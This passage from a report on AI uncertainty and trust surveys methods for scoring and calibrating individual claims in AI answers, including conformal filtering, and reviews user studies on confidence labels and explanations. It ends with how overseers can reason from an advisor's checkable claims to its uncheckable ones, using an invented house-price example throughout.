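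The fourth score measures how well sources support the claim. A small model trained to recognise entailment estimates whether a document implies the claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that such checkers did at least as well as large language models asked to rate the claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their tests assumed that a search had already found a document containing the answer, but a real search may return a document that is wrong or out of date. The checker may also count a newspaper's prediction that prices will fall as support for that claim, even if the newspaper forecasts badly.

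### Why agreement misses a repeated error

Agreement measures how often the model gives an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date and gives it 95% of the time. There is a 77% chance (0.95^5) that five new answers will all repeat it, the same as for a correct date that the model gives equally often. If the model were guessing at random among four dates, all five would match the first answer only 0.1% of the time. Asking more times would estimate the 95% more precisely but wouldn't show whether the date is right.

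Farquhar and colleagues therefore present semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which are errors that the model makes arbitrarily. Many errors are not arbitrary, and the model may repeat them when asked again. Meyer and colleagues asked for three new answers to each trivia question, and all three repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Discrimination was only 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5.

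Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Abbasli and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions built around common misconceptions. On these questions, their procedure relied on the model's stated confidence and had a calibration error of 0.412, compared with 0.112 for a method that cross-examines the model to look for contradictions.

With forecasts, agreement among repeated answers can mislead even if the advisor has made no error. Suppose an advisor always puts the chance of a fall in prices at 70%. It will answer "yes" every time someone asks whether prices will fall, so agreement will be 100%. But even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated, prices will not fall in three cases out of ten.

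### Which scores work on long answers

In a comparison published in February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, for 500 biographies and 400 sets of facts about science and geography. For each request, each model wrote one answer and ten more for comparison. An answer contained about 25 claims, which an automatic grader checked against Wikipedia. The table gives discrimination for the best version of each method, averaged over the five models.

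| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim in the other answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Position of the claim in a network linking claims to answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between answers to a question made from the claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Support for the whole sentence in the other answers | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The first method did about as well as the network and needs far less computation. Five repeated answers were nearly as good as ten.

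The third method includes the version of semantic entropy for long answers, which gets poor results partly because the text is split into single claims. For example, a sentence that lists Katherine Ryan's professions as comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer yields the claim that she was an actor. The program then prompts the model to name her profession. The model can correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, which looks like uncertainty. Asking whether she was an actor would give the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues used larger pieces of text and got better results.

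Stated confidence did worse than the first two methods here, although it beat agreement in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test. The tests used different models, answer lengths and numbers of repeats, so the ranking may not hold for another advisor.

These scores were more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. But the scores' calibration error was rarely below 0.1. Bouchard and colleagues left subjective claims out of the claim-level results, so the study doesn't show how well any method would score a recommendation.

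### Turning the score into a probability

A program converts a claim's score into a probability by checking how often past claims of the same class with similar scores turned out right. In an invented record, 200 reported facts and 80 quarterly forecasts had an agreement score of 0.9, and 188 of the facts and 44 of the forecasts turned out right. A score of 0.9 then becomes 94% for a fact and 55% for a forecast, so putting a claim in the wrong class would make its probability wrong by 39 points. If a class has too few outcomes, the program can pool them with outcomes from other classes.

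Conversion can't fix a score that ranks claims badly. On trivia, Abbasli and colleagues' claim scores for GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for rescaled token probabilities. Yet the token probabilities were better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with a discrimination of 0.77 against 0.62. The comparison is imperfect because the token probabilities applied to whole answers rather than single claims.

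A conversion that works on one kind of question may also fail on another. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scoring methods on two small models. They set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers on one set of questions, then measured the share caught on new trivia questions. The table gives the average gap between the two shares for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points.

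| Score | Threshold set on trivia | Threshold set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is true | 3.5 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 |

With a gap of 25 points, a threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 55%. Semantic entropy for GPT-4o-mini was an exception, with a slightly smaller gap when thresholds came from mathematics (4.5 points) than when they came from trivia (6.0). The study didn't include forecasts, but applying thresholds set on trivia to house-price forecasts would be at least as large a change.

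Spelling mistakes and earlier conversation did little harm to most methods. A prompt telling the model to be confident did more harm, and every method the researchers adapted to long answers worked less well on them than on short ones. Averaging the scores from all the methods sometimes helped. Results were measured on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaging raised GPT-4o-mini's result on trivia from 0.77 for the best single method to 0.83, but lowered it on mathematics from 0.69 to 0.67.

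### Removing doubtful claims

A program can also delete the claims most likely to be wrong instead of labelling them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a guarantee, using a method now called conformal filtering. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α. The procedure is then:

1. Take the answers to n earlier questions, split them into claims and score each claim.
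2. Have people mark every claim right or wrong.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, or zero if there is none.
4. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above that number.

With nine earlier answers and an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest number. If the new question is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the score of its own highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the filter removes every wrong claim. In general,

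P(every remaining claim is right) ≥ 1 − α

In tests on GPT-4, filtering raised the share of biographies with no wrong claims from about 25% to 80% but removed around half the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points and removed only a tenth of the claims.

The guarantee requires that new questions resemble the earlier ones, that someone can judge whether a claim is right, and that the program joining the remaining claims into a text leaves their content unchanged. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across questions. It may not hold for a particular kind of question, as Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. Their method adapts the guarantee to the question and weakens it when a strict one would delete too many claims.

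A filter may delete one step of an argument but keep a later step that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of these dependencies to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. But *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that a language model used to smooth the filtered text can introduce new fabrications. It proposes calibrating how the model generates answers, so that they need no repair.

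Chen and colleagues found that filtering at strict error rates often left answers empty or uninformative, and an empty answer counts as fully correct. When they calibrated the filter on GPT-4's claims and applied it to a different model, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

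Filtering suits forecasts badly even when its assumptions hold. If there is a 70% chance that prices will fall next quarter, a filter with a 10% error rate would usually have to delete the claim that they will fall, however well calibrated the 70% is. The renter should wait if the chance is above 60%, so the filter would remove the number the renter needs to decide. The advice "You should delay buying" could remain and would never count as an error, because Mohri and Hashimoto treated subjective claims as correct.

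### Putting a probability into words

An advisor may express a probability as a phrase such as "very likely". In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made of 100 estimates of the same probability. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Two forecasts can give the same likelihood but differ in certainty, since estimates that average 70% may lie close together or far apart.

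The main score, from 0 to 1, was higher when models used stronger phrases for higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose phrases like "somewhat certain", whatever the data. GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57 with an alternative measure of uncertainty. Giving the models the summary figures didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

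GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were also close to their accepted meanings, with an average error of 8 percentage points. The other models had errors of at least 24 points and tended to overstate the likelihood. A developer can avoid both problems by having ordinary software pick the phrase from a fixed table and show the number of past outcomes beside it.

### What forecasts and explanations need

Nearly all the evidence about these scores comes from questions whose answers are already known, such as trivia, biographies and school mathematics. Meyer and colleagues state that their results do not cover subjective advice or claims whose truth changes over time.

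The limitation comes from both the scores and the choice of tests. Unstable answers and low token probabilities can indicate that the model has only half learned a fact, and a document can confirm the fact. But next quarter's house prices are not in the training data or in any document. Of the four scores, only stated confidence can directly express the chance of a future event, and it needs correcting against a record of outcomes.

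A reliability signal for a forecast needs the advisor's past results at the same horizon, since results at another horizon are a weak substitute. It also needs the number of outcomes behind those results and a baseline forecast, such as how often similar events have happened in the past. The past results show whether to believe the stated probability, and the baseline shows whether the advisor does better than the past frequency alone.

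For an explanation, a program can list the implications that testers have checked. It can't convert a score in the same way, because an explanation has no single outcome. The most useful implications are those that rival explanations don't share. Suppose the renter thinks it equally likely that prices fell because of higher mortgage payments or because employers stopped hiring. If payments were the cause, bids should have fallen more among borrowers than among cash buyers. If the chance of finding this pattern is 80% when payments were the cause and 20% when hiring was, finding it raises the probability of the payments explanation from 50% to 80%. The fall in prices itself fits both explanations equally well, so it leaves the probability at 50%.

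The signal should also report how much experts disagree and about what. Economists might agree that higher interest rates lower prices but differ widely on the size of the effect, a disagreement that matters more to a central bank than to a renter.

### The house-price answer with labels

The table applies these rules to the renter's answer. All the figures, including the track records and the economists' views, are invented.

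| Claim | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mortgage rates rose last year from 5.8% to 6.5%. | Reported fact | Both figures match the published rates. |
| 2. Higher mortgage rates lower house prices, if nothing else changes. | Structural explanation | Bids fell more among borrowers than among cash buyers in three of the four regions studied. Of 20 economists, 17 accept the direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size range from 1% to 6% for each point on the mortgage rate. |
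| 3. There is a 70% chance that local house prices will fall next quarter. | Forecast, three months | Of 400 quarterly forecasts that the advisor made with 70% confidence, 55% came true. Of 250 housing claims made with the same confidence, 72% did. Prices fall in 50% of quarters. |
| 4. There is an 85% chance that local house prices will be higher in ten years than they are today. | Forecast, ten years | The advisor has no ten-year record. Prices rose over 85% of past ten-year periods, but the data cover only six decades. |
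| 5. You should delay buying. | Recommendation | Waiting pays if the chance of a fall next quarter is above 60%. The advisor does not know your rent or how long you plan to stay. |

The second claim now includes the condition that the original answer left out. Its label gives no probability that the claim is right, because no set of outcomes would justify one. The fourth claim has the highest stated probability, but that is just the past frequency. Existing methods could produce the first label from the answer and a document. The other labels would require someone to collect the records, studies or expert opinions beforehand, and the last label also depends on the renter's own gains and losses.

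The recommendation doesn't need its own confidence score because it follows from the third claim and what the renter stands to gain or lose. On average, waiting loses the renter £1,500 if the chance of a fall is 55%, as the quarterly record suggests, but gains them £3,600 if it is 72%, as the housing record suggests. A high agreement score for "You should delay buying" would have hidden this difference, because it shows only that the advisor gives the same advice each time.

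## What people do with claim-level signals

Telling the renter that 55% of the advisor's quarterly forecasts came true helps only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers can test whether a signal like this helps by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and varying the information beside them. To know what the signal adds, they also need to know how much people trust different answers without it.

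### How people spread trust without a signal

Before today's AI advisors existed, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined whether losing trust in one part of a system affects trust in the rest. If a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, fails to brake, the driver may lose trust in the cruise control alone or may start to doubt the car's other automated systems too. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) calls the first response component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. These correspond to granular and global trust in an AI advisor.

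In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people monitored two gauges while following a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), which introduced the terms in its title, found that people who had one perfect aid and one unreliable aid tended to treat the two as a unit. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, ask whether distrust could spread further, so that a failure of an airliner's automatic oxygen masks would also lower passengers' trust in the people on board.

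System-wide trust, like global trust in an advisor, can lead people to ignore a good aid or follow a bad one, but it isn't always a mistake. If two aids share a sensor, a failure in one is a reason to doubt the other. The claims in an AI answer come from the same model and often from the same documents, so an error about last year's mortgage rates is a reason to doubt a forecast based on those rates. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the advisor's account of how mortgages work.

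People seem to make some distinctions of this kind with language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. When the two questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate.

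A small language model trained on these responses predicted fairly well when people would change their minds, with a discrimination of 0.81. Using only whether the first answer was right and whether the two questions came from the same task gave a discrimination of 0.69. People were therefore using a finer sense of which questions go together. The trained model also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

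The abilities of AI systems don't follow the pattern people expect. Llama 2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one football question but not in another that was almost identical. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

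For this reason, a better model can produce worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, with invented numbers added, a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. The user sees this and gives it only the arithmetic questions, so all its answers are right. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user assumes it can also do the easier calculus and gives it all 300 questions, so a third of its answers are wrong.

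Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by comparing their answers with what people would probably expect of them. Expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted far more, as they would for a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure it is right. However, the scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expectations were also predicted by the trained program, not collected from people choosing tasks, and the models are now several generations old.

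In a much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer each. Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot's responses before and after learning whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen some signal of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Some of this asymmetry may come from the scale, since a rating that starts above the middle has more room to fall than to rise.

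### How explanations persuade

Most AI answers come with an explanation, which readers use to judge whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well the participants' and the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

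| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information that their explanations didn't convey. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

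In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A".

Words of doubt lowered people's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, users' confidence was better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to the same questions was right 39% of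 the time.

The content of an explanation matters as well as its length. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was right for four of them. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation and judged whether the answers were right.

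| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |

Only the explanations that gave arguments both for and against an answer were clearly balanced. People who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The reasoning summary had the same effect, but weaker. Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Arguments for the answer alone raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four, so they did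 carry some information. False trust, the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation.

Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the explanations is uncertain. Participants also rated whether the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer, and feeling that they understood was no sign that the answer was right. When they said the reasoning had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they said it hadn't.

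This matters for the renter's second claim, that higher mortgage rates lower house prices. The explanation is easy to follow: higher rates raise monthly payments, so buyers bid less. But an advisor could explain the opposite claim just as clearly.

### Signals for whole answers, steps and words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested directly whether finer signals help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web before giving their own answer. All four groups of 48 read the same text, but the signal differed:

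- The first group saw no signal.
- The second saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- The fourth saw the text with uncertain words in red, darker for greater uncertainty.

| Signal | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Own answer right |
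|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Steps | 82% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

Word-level signals raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with a rise of about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gain and loss in accuracy cancelled out. If nine in ten had been right, the same shift would have raised accuracy by almost five points. Whether more agreement helps or hurts therefore depends on how reliable the advisor is.

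Step-level signals left agreement unchanged, but people checked outside sources less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a signal, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper's figures for link-clicking are not fully consistent, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

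People who saw the diagram searched the web on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. Without a signal, the rate didn't clearly differ between wrong and right answers. The diagram may therefore have helped people search when an answer needed checking, even though they searched less overall.

None of the signals clearly changed accuracy, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. Each group gave 384 answers, so even if all the answers were independent, the difference in accuracy between two groups would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

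The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a signal's level of detail, because the scoring method and the display varied with it. The scores for whole answers and steps came from asking the model how sure it was, and the scores for words came from token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues chose methods that developers use at each level and removed obvious conflicts between them, which makes the test realistic. But if people ignored the red words, the cause could be the colouring, the scores or the level of detail.

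Token probabilities are a particularly poor guide here because they partly reflect word choice and can be high for errors the model has learned. A wrong dose may therefore stay unmarked, and a reader may take the lack of red as reassurance. The scores were also uncalibrated, and some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

### Warnings, labels and links to evidence

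Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also highlighted uncertain words, but got a different result. They recruited 400 people for two tasks, answering logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a general warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning.

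Bo and colleagues wanted to know whether people followed good advice and ignored bad advice. They measured this with a ratio:

appropriate reliance = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed

Suppose people follow 80% of helpful advice and 60% of harmful advice, a ratio of 1.33. A warning that lowers these figures to 60% and 45% reduces over-reliance but leaves the ratio unchanged. People have become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

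On the logic questions, both the highlighting and the hidden answer made people more likely to reject harmful advice, but neither clearly improved the ratio. Only the general warning did (p = 0.04). The warning was the same for every piece of advice, so it couldn't have shown anyone which advice was wrong. It may have made people think harder, or the result may be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. No intervention improved the ratio on the bean-counting task.

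People could have gained a lot by choosing better between their own answers and the AI's. They got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

Highlighted words made people in this experiment less willing to follow bad advice, but in the medical study they increased agreement with the AI. This may be because the people answering logic questions had already committed to their own answer, so a highlighted word gave them a reason to keep it, while the people answering medical questions read the AI's answer first.

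Warren and colleagues tested labels for whole answers. Different participants saw a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, sources with a sentence about confidence, or nothing. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. Uninformative confidence labels therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

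Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected their trust. Warren and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make a decision, and each person saw only one answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would learn to use an accurate label over time.

Interviews with eight AI users suggest that a confidence percentage needs an explanation. Some took a confidence of 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, which would leave a user no reason to check it. Several switched between meanings in the same interview.

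A display can also show readers what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists the most doubtful parts of a long answer in order of priority, describes how each might be wrong and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both, on different texts. For each text, participants could make five checks, such as looking at Wikipedia or asking another model, and then wrote a note for whoever would take over the work.

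| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Right judgements about the text checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All these differences are statistically clear except the one in correct judgements. Participants chose the system's first suggestion for how to check in only 43 of 90 cases, so they weren't simply obeying it. But some stopped reading the unmarked text carefully, and one said they would never check an unmarked sentence. The number of wasted checks doesn't measure this problem, because it leaves out errors in text that nobody checks.

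Another approach is to connect each claim to its source. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) presents an interface for questions about research papers. The interface splits both the answer and the papers into claims, matches them, and flags evidence in the answer that seems to have no support in the papers. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. The 26 researchers who tested it trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary display of sources.

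Lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high. A short answer always leaves something out, so the list of omitted claims could lower trust even in an answer with no errors.

### Why trust, agreement, checking and accuracy come apart

The experiments measured different outcomes, and a signal that improved one often left the others unchanged.

| Study and signal | Trust or confidence | Agreement with the AI | Checking | Right answers |
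|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matches the model's confidence | Closer to the AI's true accuracy | Not compared | Not measured | No improvement |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, words | No clear change | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, steps | Less confidence in own answer | No clear change | Less | No clear change |
| Bo and colleagues, highlighted words on logic questions | Lower opinion of the advice | Less when the advice was harmful | Not measured | No clear change |
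| Warren and colleagues, labels for whole answers | Small changes that disappeared | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mei and colleagues, prioritised list | Not compared | Not measured | Fewer wasted checks | No clear change |

The medical study showed that agreeing with the AI helps only when the AI is right. Checking a claim helps only if the person can find the right answer. Suppose 80 of an advisor's 100 claims are right, and a signal marks 15 of the 20 wrong claims and 20 of the right ones. The user accepts the 65 unmarked claims, of which 60 are right, and checks the other 35.

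If checking leads to the right conclusion 90% of the time, the user judges 60 + 0.9 × 35 = 91.5 claims correctly, compared with 80 for someone who accepts everything. If checking is no better than tossing a coin, the user judges only 77.5 correctly. The signal and the user's behaviour are the same in both cases. The user does better than accepting everything only if more than about 57% of the checks lead to the right conclusion.

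The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the disappointing evidence on accuracy. Researchers choose hard questions so that participants can't ignore the AI, but participants then can't answer them on their own. One person in the medical study reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

If the renter learns that the chance of a fall in prices is 55% instead of 70%, they know not to wait, because waiting is worthwhile only above 60%. They can decide this without knowing anything about housing that the advisor doesn't. A reader who doubts a medical answer, however, still doesn't know the right one. Quiz questions may therefore understate the value of a good signal for decisions where the user knows the stakes and has a reasonable alternative to following the advice.

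Changes in confidence are also hard to judge without knowing how accurate people are. In the medical study, step-level signals lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. Since about a third of those answers were wrong, this may have been a small improvement, although a five-point scale can't show how much confidence was warranted.

### Poor signals or a poor idea?

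Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how people would use an accurate signal. The medical study used uncalibrated scores, two studies relied on token probabilities, and the labels in the largest study were unrelated to whether the claims were true. None of the experiments showed users how often similar claims had turned out to be right.

Calibration alone would not solve the problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated score for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. The score separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, so cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. A user who relied on this score would face the same trade-off, even if it were displayed well.

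Other failures would remain even with an excellent signal. People would still disagree about what 85% means unless the label defined it. They might still skip unmarked text, which is harmless only if the signal rarely misses an error. Checking less saves effort when a signal is accurate, but it is dangerous when the signal comes from the same model that made the mistake.

*U-Lens* had the best results. It gives very detailed signals but shows few of them, and it attaches a reason and a next step to each. This suggests that detail isn't harmful in itself. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the display. Participants complained that the sentence labels marked too many sentences, so *U-Lens* may have done better partly because its list was more accurate.

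None of these experiments labelled claims by type or horizon. Their signals applied to pieces of text, such as a word, a step or a whole answer. A word-level display of the renter's three-month and ten-year forecasts could colour "fall" red in one and leave "higher" unmarked in the other for reasons unrelated to their horizons. Labels for type and horizon would be easier to understand, since readers can see for themselves that a claim is about the next ten years, but it is unknown whether readers would act on them.

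An experiment could test whether claim-level records improve decisions by giving four groups the same answers from an AI advisor and asking them to make decisions with real money at stake. One group would see no record, another the advisor's overall record, and a third its record for each type of claim and horizon. The fourth would see the same records as the third, but matched to the wrong claim types and horizons. If the fourth group did as well as the third, any benefit from the records would come only from making people more careful, as a general warning might.

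Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. It would need about 1,400 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good decisions from 65% to 70%, compared with 384 in the medical study. It would also need decisions whose break-even points lie between the overall record and the records of the separate classes, because otherwise even perfect labels would appear useless.

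## What overseers can do about claims that cannot be checked

The renter makes one decision from one answer, but an overseer, such as a developer, auditor, regulator or institution that uses the advisor, sees thousands of answers. The overseer can record them, compare them with later outcomes and set rules for how people use them. Suppose a housing advice service gives the advisor to 20,000 renters. A wrong estimate of the chance that prices will fall would mislead all of them, but the service, unlike any single renter, has the resources to test the estimate.

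The service can check last year's mortgage rates today and next quarter's prices in a few months. It can't check the ten-year forecast until 2036, and it may never learn whether mortgage rates were the main reason for a fall in prices. It has to decide whether a good record on checkable claims is a reason to trust the others.

### The novice and the expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no knowledge of a field can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of the experts' interests or biases, and track records.

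Track records may be the best of these, but novices who can't judge claims in a field seem unable to judge how often an expert has been right. Goldman answers that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has knowledge or methods that other people lack. That is a reason to believe the astronomer's other claims about the subject, including those the novice still can't judge.

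A success is stronger evidence when it is harder to achieve by guessing. A guesser has a one in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes/no questions right in a row, but only a one in 10,000 chance of picking the one medicine out of 10,000 that cures a patient.

Agreement between experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. If expert A already supports a claim, the extra weight of expert B's support is

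P(B agrees, given that A does and the claim is true) / P(B agrees, given that A does and the claim is false)

An overseer who can't check an advisor's claim can ask whether a second source agrees with it. To see how much that agreement should count, the overseer divides the chance that the source would agree if the claim is right by the chance that it would agree if the claim is wrong, then multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. If the source simply repeats whatever the advisor believes, the ratio is 1 and its agreement adds nothing. Suppose the overseer gives the advisor's explanation a 50% chance of being right. A second AI system, trained on much the same text, would agree 90% of the time if the explanation is right and 80% if it is wrong, so its agreement raises the chance only to 53%. An economist would agree 90% of the time if it is right and 30% if it is wrong, so the economist's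 agreement raises the chance to 75%.

Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise. AI advisors nearly always reply this way. On bias, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer score an advisor.

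*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is sceptical of the whole approach, though it agrees that novices are unlikely to settle the experts' dispute themselves. Goldman concedes that novices seldom have access to track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right. An overseer of an AI advisor is better placed because it can build the record itself.

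### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Applied to an AI advisor, the inference has three premises:

1. The advisor has a good record on checkable claims.
2. The same process produces its uncheckable claims.
3. Neither training nor incentives treat the two kinds of claim differently.

If all three conditions hold, the advisor is probably about as reliable on uncheckable claims as on checkable ones. Astronomers who predict eclipses come close to meeting them. They use the same calculations for an eclipse next year and one in 2130, and have no reason to be careless about the later one.

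An overseer with enough known outcomes can test the advisor's record directly, but the record has to come from similar claims. Accuracy on quarterly forecasts is some guide to accuracy on a ten-year forecast, though in a tournament on existential risk, forecasters' near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. A high score on published facts is little evidence that the advisor's forecasts or explanations are right.

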